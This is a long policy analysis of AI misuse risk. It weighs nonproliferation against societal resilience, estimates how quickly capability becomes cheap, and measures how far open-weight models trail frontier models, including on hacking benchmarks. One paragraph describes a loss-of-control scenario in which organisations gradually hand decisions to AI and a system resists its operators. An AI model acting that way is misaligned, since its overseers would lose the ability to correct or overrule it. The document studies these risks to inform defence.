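Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting toxin-prediction tools, for example by offering them only through a supplier that filters and logs what they produce. They concede that a determined attacker could build a similar tool, but they would rather have fewer people capable of causing harm. They are more doubtful about restrictions to prevent spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a victim a personalised, deceptive message. A filter could not easily distinguish such a message from an ordinary marketing email, and blocking both would hurt many honest businesses.

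### A cheap means of mass destruction

Bostrom considers how much control a society might need in the worst case. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and once he tells them, the secret has begun to spread. A government could close every physics department, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate batteries and ban glass, but some would always remain.

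In Bostrom's terms, a Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and easy to use that, with today's limited policing, the few people willing to destroy civilisation (the "apocalyptic residual") would almost certainly devastate it. How easy the technology has to be depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because a single success would be enough.

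Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying, so Bostrom concludes that states would have to detect and stop attacks while they are being prepared. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. Building it would take many years, but the warning before an attack might be days or hours, so a government that waits for proof of the danger could be too late.

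Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology exists, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He acknowledges that the same surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion. He gives no overall verdict on whether to build it, but argues that the more likely a Type-1 vulnerability is, the stronger the reason to accept intrusive control. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

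How far the argument applies to AI depends on what an attacker needs besides knowledge. In the imagined history, knowledge is the only thing that is scarce, because the materials are household items. A model that explains how to grow a virus would supply expertise, but the attacker would still need materials, equipment and some skill in handling them. While those remain hard to get, a society can control them without watching everyone. A cyberattack is closer to Bostrom's case, because the attacker needs little besides knowledge and a computer, but most cyberattacks do far less damage than a nuclear bomb.

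### Why controls weaken as costs fall

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation. She agrees that better AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, that society can't reliably stop them now, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to prevent widespread access to the models.

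Her comparison with a bomb that needs less uranium every year explains why. Inspectors have to watch more and more people, each with less material to hide. They can spot an enrichment plant from the air, but to find a few grams of metal they have to search someone's house.

A short calculation shows how quickly controls on AI would have to tighten. Suppose that controls multiply an attacker's cost of training a dangerous model by k, and that this cost falls by a factor of r each year. The controls delay the attacker by

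delay in years = log k / log r

In the worked example near the start, the cost of a fixed capability fell 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, doubling the attacker's cost delays access by about six months, and multiplying it by ten delays access by about 19 months. Each additional year of delay requires another 4.2-fold increase, so preventing access for a decade would mean raising the cost almost two-million-fold. If costs fall tenfold a year, doubling them delays access by less than four months. These estimates assume that the attacker has to train the model, and the delay ends at once if someone publishes or steals the weights.

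AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Michael O'Hanlon, in the Brookings collection, notes that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and that governments have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but that better methods reduce the number of chips needed, and anyone can copy a method. The article concludes that export controls give a country time before others catch up, and that the main question is how to use that time.

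An imperfect restriction can still be useful. In the calculation of attackers above, a policy that kept the number of capable people at one million instead of 100 million would reduce the expected number of attackers from 100 to one. Many would-be attackers are impatient or unskilled, and a little inconvenience may stop them. The calculation is a much stronger argument against controls that are supposed to last indefinitely than against controls that delay the spread of a capability by two years for a definite purpose.

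### Preparing for wide availability

Toner proposes instead to make the most of the adaptation buffer, the time between when someone can clearly forecast a capability and when attackers can get it. Forecasting the capability earlier or delaying attackers' access would lengthen the buffer.

One way to give defenders more time is to extend the delay between a private frontier model and an openly available equivalent. Toner values the existing delay and supports limited nonproliferation to prolong it. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities so that defenders can start preparing earlier. AI companies have begun to run uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. A good forecast gives defenders extra time without restricting anyone's access.

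Toner, who says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, sketches some possible defences. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, pay for defensive software that uses the best available models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for DNA, develop vaccines and antivirals that work on many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Many of these measures don't involve AI, and they would also help against attackers who don't use it. The disease measures would help against natural outbreaks too.

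Some people expect the leaders' more advanced models to provide the defence, since a newer model could repair the flaws that an older one finds. Toner agrees that this can partly work in some cases, but she treats better models as one part of preparation because someone still has to put the repairs into the software that hospitals and utilities use.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) classifies such measures by where they interrupt an attack. It traces harm from the development of a capability through its diffusion and use to an initial harm and its wider impact. Capability-modifying interventions change what companies develop or release. Adaptation assumes that the capability exists and has spread, and acts on the later stages through avoidance, defence and remedy. If a terrorist group used AI to attack a power grid, avoidance would make the attempt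 harder or riskier, for instance through better detection of intruders and international agreements to prosecute them. Defence would reduce the chance that the attempt succeeds, for instance by finding and patching flaws. Remedy would limit the damage from an outage, with backup generators for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the grid.

They expect measures aimed at capabilities to become less practical as costs fall, and cite an estimate by Rahman and colleagues that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule set at an absolute level of capability would apply to more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually to private citizens, while a rule based on relative performance might stay workable for longer. Toner draws a similar distinction between a fixed-capability target and a frontier target, but they use theirs to explain why restrictions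 need other measures alongside them.

Adaptation also has to continue as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Under that definition, a country with a large stockpile of masks isn't resilient if it can't recognize that the next threat will be to its water supply.

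### Resilience as ordinary policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most sustained case for resilience. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend it as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks and argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They consider nonproliferation infeasible and probably counterproductive, according to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The summary groups their resilience policies into protection for democratic institutions and civil society, the technical and policy skills needed for good defences, measures that help whatever AI turns out to be like, and measures that assume people stay in control of it.

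A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, objects to nonproliferation because it "relies on a single chokepoint". If one dangerous model leaks, the policy has failed for that model everywhere. But when defences are spread across email providers, DNA suppliers, hospitals and banks, an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. This is a good argument as long as the defences are separate, which they aren't if the companies all depend on the same vulnerable software.

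The follow-up also makes an argument from liberty. In passages that Downes quotes, it describes extraordinary interventions as ones that restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. Controls on models usually do the first two. A ban on publishing a model's weights would affect thousands of harmless users to stop a few dangerous ones. But societies already accept some such restrictions. Anderljung and Hazell mention the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which also restrict chemicals that have legitimate uses. Waiting for proof is reasonable when the first harm will be small enough to learn from, but not when it could be a pandemic.

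The case for resilience doesn't require believing that AI is normal. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, rejects that premise but suggests that the policy conclusions may be correct anyway. It argues that because AI is so unusual, a country can't safely slow down its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### Whether preparation can be quick enough

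How reassuring resilience should be depends partly on how quickly AI's effects arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and judges that preparations for catastrophic risk are on track. Decades would be enough to replace most of the vulnerable software in a power grid. Toner expects much less time, and says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

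By her account, one buffer began some time ago. In spring 2025 she judged that companies could already foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens, and that work on defences should start. If that buffer lasts a couple of years, most of it has now passed.

Buffers can also shrink without warning. Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. No company could then withhold the capability, and defenders would start at the same time as attackers. Whether defences can keep up in practice is partly an empirical question, but they may not be ready when the ability spreads.

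The slowest part may be getting people to act. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up concedes that resilience needs investment from many more actors than nonproliferation does. A government can write to five AI companies in an afternoon, but hospitals, water companies and local councils are far more numerous, and some can't afford a security specialist. Even a prominent warning may not produce a steady response. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that American officials showed interest in clamping down on AI risks after Anthropic announced its cybersecurity model Mythos in April 2026, then met resistance from figures aligned with Silicon Valley. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect future risks to be harder to handle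 ad hoc.

Qi Haotian, in the Brookings collection, notes that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and lack the capacity to enforce rules against it. He would prioritize strengthening institutions and technical safeguards over broadly limiting the spread of AI, and he wants the United States and China to contribute to that work abroad. Richer countries have a selfish reason to support this work, since an epidemic that starts in a country with weak disease monitoring will probably reach them too.

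Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have a lot of experience with new tools being misused but none with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would help against an AI takeover. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to one form of loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand their decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human oversight, and removing AI systems that make harmful decisions. These measures could slow the process, but only if people can still overrule the AI. Dealing with a system that was already resisting its operators would require controls on the frontier developer that built it.

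### Delay as common ground

When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, they often say they want only to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models, and give defenders a head start. They also tend to worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists, and she suspects that some talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. She thinks arguing this way hurts their credibility, because their audience hears a demand for permanent and invasive controls.

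Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as an exception who want to prevent access indefinitely, but their paper calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and presents it as a way to gain time for resilience. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both the 2023 case for restricting some capabilities and the 2024 case for adaptation, which recommends releasing frontier models in stages to give society longer to adapt. Even Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first require specialised equipment and training, and that restricting access in those early years could allow time to introduce lasting countermeasures.

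Several writers also agree on restricting access to the physical ingredients of an attack. Toner would screen orders for synthetic DNA, and O'Hanlon would screen the people who use advanced synthesis tools. Anderljung and Hazell think that checks by chemical suppliers probably matter even more than restrictions on toxin-prediction models. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. These restrictions don't weaken merely because AI gets cheaper. They would weaken if synthesis machines became as cheap and common as printers, which is why Bostrom would act before people own them.

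The main disagreement is about what to do if a buffer is about to end before the defences are ready. Someone persuaded by Bostrom would tighten the controls, including controls on ordinary people, because a single failure could be irreversible. Toner would focus on whatever preparation was still possible, since the controls would be getting less effective anyway. Her answer is more convincing for cyberattacks, which a country can usually survive and learn from, than for an engineered pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their follow-up that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into nonproliferation when it would be more onerous and less effective than the preparation they had put off.

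## How fast capability becomes cheap, and whether the leaders stay ahead

Toner's plan works only if the adaptation buffer is long enough to prepare in, and Belfield's works only if the companies he would regulate stay ahead of everyone else. Both depend on how fast capability becomes cheap. Researchers measure this by estimating the cost of training a model to a fixed level, the price of running a model at that level, and the capability lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and appearing in open-weight or cheap models.

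These can change independently. If a leading company published its best model tomorrow, the lag would fall to zero without making training any cheaper.

### The cost of training to a fixed level

Researchers estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by comparing models of different ages and sizes, since nobody retrains GPT-4 every year to measure it directly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to fit equations that predict a model's error from its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

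*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets its sixfold estimate by putting models on a common scale according to their scores on many tests, then comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same point. Benchmark scores reflect the gains from the later training that turns a text predictor into a good programmer or mathematician. Error in predicting text misses much of those gains, which is probably one reason the benchmark estimate is higher.

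Chips improve 1.49-fold a year. If efficiency also improves 2.5-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's pooled estimate, the cost of a fixed capability falls 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 million capability costs $1 million after three and a half years. The same drop takes just over two years if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and about 20 months if it improves tenfold, which is Ho's best guess.

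Individual models can beat these averages. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released six and a half months later, scores 148 and took about 1/86 as much compute. This comparison overstates the gain, because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. GPT-5, a fairer comparison, came out less than six months before Kimi K2.5 and took about 11 times as much compute, and their scores are too close to tell apart.

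Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both closed models as speculative. All such figures also leave out the compute used for failed experiments and for any stronger model whose outputs went into the training data, so a newcomer trying to copy Kimi K2.5 would have to pay for more than the final run.

### The price of running a model

For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used current and past prices from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to calculate what it cost to run each model through a benchmark. At a given score, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of the decline comes from competition, since a company can lower its price without becoming more efficient. To remove this effect, they looked only at open-weight models, which many firms can host and which therefore sell close to cost. They then divided out the improvement in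 hardware, which left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

Epoch AI had found much steeper declines in March 2025, from ninefold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. That analysis tracked the price per token, which can fall while the price of an answer rises. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens to answer a question. The answer costs one cent. If a new model charges $1 per million tokens but generates 20,000 tokens of intermediate steps, its answer costs two cents. Someone planning an attack cares about the cost of the finished job, so the slower estimate is more useful.

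In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the cost of using different models for hacking tasks. Each comparison covers tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12 four months later. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 five months later.

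The saving is 2.5-fold with GLM-5.2 and about 45-fold with DeepSeek. A 45-fold fall in five months can't be mainly due to better methods, and much of it is probably the difference between what Anthropic and DeepSeek choose to charge. Tasks that both models always solve are also likely to be the easier ones. On a long simulated attack, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the DeepSeek model got less far than a Claude model released seven months earlier, which was already below the frontier at its release.

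### How far open models trail

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. They use different tests and different definitions of a match.

Epoch AI applied its general index to models released between January 2023 and October 2025, then repeated the exercise for the first five months of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of software, science, mathematics and hacking for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For hacking alone, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index like the one Epoch AI had built for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about turning a software flaw into a working attack. The most recent general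 figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used a progress index from Artificial Analysis. AISI returned to the subject in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Source | Date | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
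| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on general tests | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tests | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
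| AISI | December 2026 | New simulated attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The lag between open models and the frontier shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability grew slightly between its two studies. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber ability fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and by December AISI judged that the lag had "broadly held". Epoch AI's two indices suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

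Even if the lag stays constant, widely available abilities keep growing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the five-month lag they describe is close to the independent estimates.

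An individual can't necessarily run an open-weight model. In the table, only the gaming-card study measures what an individual can run. Epoch AI found that a card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from July 2025, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

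That study is more than a year old, and the leading open models are now much too large to fit on a gaming card. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory. The card in the study has 32, so its owner would need 16 of them. A small company or a criminal can rent a suitable server by the hour, although the server's owner might notice misuse. Organisations can therefore use a capability some months before people can run it on their own computers at home.

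### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how a match is defined. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the test data. This rule is generous because it treats the two models as tied unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six.

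The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag drops at each major open release and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so a figure from release day makes the followers look closer than they usually are.

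Benchmark tuning is a more serious problem. Developers can study a public test and train on similar material, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for a gap, but on SWE-Bench Verified alone the two models would have looked nearly equal. The three mathematics tests were even less informative, since both models scored above 95% on each.

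*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, also found that open models trailed by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. Most headline estimates of the lag rely heavily on public tests, so the lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than they suggest.

Long tasks also favour the leaders. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks, which each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. AISI also had models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill needed at that point or the ability to sustain a long plan. Overall, it got about as far as a model released almost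 seven months before it. AISI considers these simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are few of them.

A model can be close to the frontier in general and far behind in one subject. Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 95 days behind the frontier when it launched, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reported that it came third on Artificial Analysis's main index. But it was far behind in the cyber tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

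Developers sometimes try to limit a model's hacking skills before releasing its weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut back the hacking material in the model's training data before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro still became the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. Either the cut was too small or much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove.

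Unreleased models can make the published lags too short, as both Raschka and Epoch AI acknowledge. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. A lag measured from general release leaves out the months when those defenders already had the model, and those months are part of the adaptation buffer.

On the other hand, AISI's tests may overstate how far open models lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with time and money could also retrain an open model for a particular purpose. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag on difficult work, and defenders have little evidence to justify planning for more than ten months.

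### How followers catch up

Followers are catching up without matching the leaders' computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of DeepSeek's main model grew only from 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in December 2024 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ a year later. Its score rose from 133 to 146 in that time, more than the average gap between open and closed models. Better methods and data must account for nearly all of the gain.

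Some of those methods came from other companies. A follower can skip the approaches that failed, and it can often read about the one that worked. Interconnects describes two examples. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, moved very quickly to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, before many American companies had released a reasoning model. Moonshot made Kimi K3 by scaling up what the whole field already knew about, such as data, algorithms and tools, "with far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI.

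Cheaper chips also help, though slowly. The computing power that a fixed budget buys grows 1.49-fold a year, or about fivefold in four years. A well-run follower can gain more than that from one year of better methods.

### What distillation contributes

Distillation gives a follower some of the leader's ability directly. In its original form, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If q is the teacher's probability for token i and p is the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce

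loss = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

Ordinary text shows only which word came next. The teacher's probabilities also show how reasonable each other word would have been, so the student learns more from every example. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide most of these probabilities, so outsiders train their own model to imitate the text of its answers.

This can still work very well. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) describes how the company retrained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. One was Qwen2.5 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the graduate-level science questions mentioned above, the original scored 47% and the distilled version 62%, according to scores collected by Epoch AI. Six weeks later Alibaba released a model of the same size, QwQ-32B, that scored 59%. Alibaba had trained it mainly with reinforcement learning,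 in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In this case distillation made the ability cheaper and available some weeks earlier, but Alibaba was about to reach nearly the same level without copying R1.

Collecting answers costs little. If a follower buys a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, it pays $250,000. But these ten billion tokens are less than a thousandth of the roughly 15 trillion used to train a large open model. The follower still needs a capable model to start with, and must pay for that itself.

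People disagree about how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Amodei thinks it can bring China's best models within a few months of America's, which implies they would otherwise be further behind. The newsletter Interconnects gives Moonshot's engineers much more of the credit. Neither is neutral, because Amodei's company sells the models that followers copy and Interconnects has long championed open models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Anson Ho considers both distillation and talent as ways for a follower to compete.

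Distillation probably explains part of the last few months of catching up and very little of the rest. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1 within 64 days of that model's release, which is enough time to collect answers and retrain an existing model on them, but far too little to build a trillion-parameter model from scratch. If Moonshot used older Claude models as teachers instead, distillation alone would not have brought Kimi to Fable 5.1's level, because a student that only imitates rarely surpasses its teacher. Better evidence would come from a company that had lost access to stronger models. If it soon fell several months further behind, Amodei would be right about how much it had been copying.

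### Whether small budgets converge on large ones

A capability becomes cheap whether or not the leaders stay ahead, so the fixed-capability target matters in either case. The frontier target matters less if they lose their lead, because a regulator who watches five companies would then miss many others with models of about the same quality.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that this will happen. The meek models of the title are those with small training budgets. The prediction starts from scaling laws, which are equations fitted to experiments that show how a model's error in predicting text falls as its training compute C grows:

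L(C) = E + k × C⁻ᵃ

E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the avoidable error, which shrinks ever more slowly as compute grows. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published for the Chinchilla model in 2022, a is about 0.15, so a hundredfold increase in compute removes only about half of the avoidable error.

Now suppose that a small developer has compute b and the leader has R times as much. The gap between their errors is

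gap = k × b⁻ᵃ × (1 − R⁻ᵃ)

However large R becomes, the last factor never exceeds 1, so the leader's advantage can't exceed k × b⁻ᵃ, which is the small developer's avoidable error. That error falls every year as better chips and methods raise the effective compute that the same budget buys, so the leader's advantage in performance can shrink even while its lead in compute grows.

The rates in the worked example near the start can illustrate this. The leader again begins with a $100 million run, while a small developer spends $1 million every year. Both benefit equally from better methods and cheaper chips. The errors are calculated with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

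| Year | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Small developer's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | 0.221 | 0.109 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 1,300 times | 0.142 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 16,000 times | 0.092 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 2.6 million times | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.034 |

The gap shrinks by more than two-thirds in eight years, even though the leader keeps spending more. By then, the leader's latest training run would cost about $2.6 trillion. If the leader could not afford that, the small developer would catch up sooner.

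Measured in time, however, the same small developer falls further behind. It needs 3.2 years to reach the leader's year 0 level, and it reaches the leader's year 2 level only in year 7, a lag of five years. The performance gap can shrink while the lag grows because the leader improves slowly near the floor, where a small difference in error represents years of work. Steady lags of a few months, like those in the earlier table, are therefore weak evidence about convergence. They also describe companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose budgets are far from small.

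### When a small difference still matters

The prediction depends on whether a small difference in error means a small difference in what models can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue from benchmark results and theory that the two are closely related. This seems right for short tasks, but small errors accumulate over a long task, so a small difference in error could become a large difference in what models can complete.

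Suppose a small developer's model fails at 1% of steps and the leader's at 0.5%. The difference is hardly noticeable on a single step, but if a task takes 100 steps and every one must succeed, the small developer's model completes it 37% of the time and the leader's 61%. If the failure rates later fall to 0.1% and 0.05%, both models complete the 100-step task more than 90% of the time, but on a 1,000-step task the results are again 37% and 61%. These figures exaggerate the effect, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but they show how small developers could catch up on any given task while the leaders keep an advantage on longer ones. AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed further on the simulated network than on short tasks fits this pattern, though it covers only one model.

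The equation also describes only one kind of training, in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and developers can keep making those problems harder. Nobody knows of a floor like E for that kind of training. If there isn't one, the leader may always be able to gain from more compute.

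### Methods that pay off at scale

In the table, efficiency triples for both developers. This overstates the small developer's gain if the best new methods help mainly those with the most compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish innovations that help at every scale from compute-dependent ones, which help disproportionately at high compute. They measure both by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the old method's training compute to match the new one.

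They tested several innovations on small versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Those they had classed as useful at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse, but as the models grew, performance became about equal to that of the old method. This trend fits the theory, but the experiment did not reach a scale where these innovations brought a clear benefit, so evidence that they do has to come from elsewhere.

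The best evidence comes from a comparison of transformers with LSTMs by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in which the transformer's advantage grew from 6-fold to 26-fold as compute rose 30-fold. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would get only about a seventh of the leader's gain from the same invention. This extrapolates a long way from very small models, and the transformer may be an exception.

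Such methods could make the leader's advantage shrink far more slowly, though they would not remove the limit on it. In the table, the small developer's avoidable error halves about every three years. If the developer benefited only from cheaper chips and not from new methods, halving the error would take 13 years. A government could reasonably treat a lead that long as lasting.

Large followers are in a better position than small ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot train with more than 10²⁴ operations, millions of times more than these experiments used, so they can probably use most compute-dependent methods themselves. University groups and individuals would lose the most. A dozen companies could end up close together at the front, with a widening gap behind them. That would suit neither a regulator who wants to deal with five companies nor one who expects everyone to have the same capability.

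Researchers could decide between the two theories by tracking the performance gap between developers whose budgets differ by a known ratio. They would have to do this for several years, use private tests that no model is close to completing, and exclude models distilled from the leader's. If Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are right, the gap will narrow even while the leader's share of compute grows. If the most valuable methods depend on scale, the gap will stay the same or widen.

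The gap between open and closed models has not narrowed so far. Epoch AI put the average gap at about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in the first five months of 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This slightly favors the view that the lead will last, but the period is short, the budgets are mostly secret, and some of the open models probably learned from closed ones. A quicker test would be for a developer to train models of several sizes with and without each recent innovation and see whether the gain increases with compute. Only the largest companies can afford to do this near the frontier, and they have good commercial reasons to keep the results private.

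## Whether society can defend against cheap cyber and biological misuse in time

If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability about six months after frontier models, defenders have roughly that long to prepare. A software company can sometimes write a fix in a day and send it to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine has to pass trials before factories can make it in bulk. But a biological attacker faces physical obstacles that a hacker doesn't.

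The year 2026 is a fairly good test case for cybersecurity, because selected defenders had Claude Mythos Preview for about four months before an open-weight model came close to matching it. Biology has had no such episode, so the evidence for it comes from laboratory trials and past epidemics.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, along with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, explains that the company withheld the model from the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. About 50 partners used the model to look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic also ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

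Finding flaws was the easy part. The partners found more than ten thousand of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

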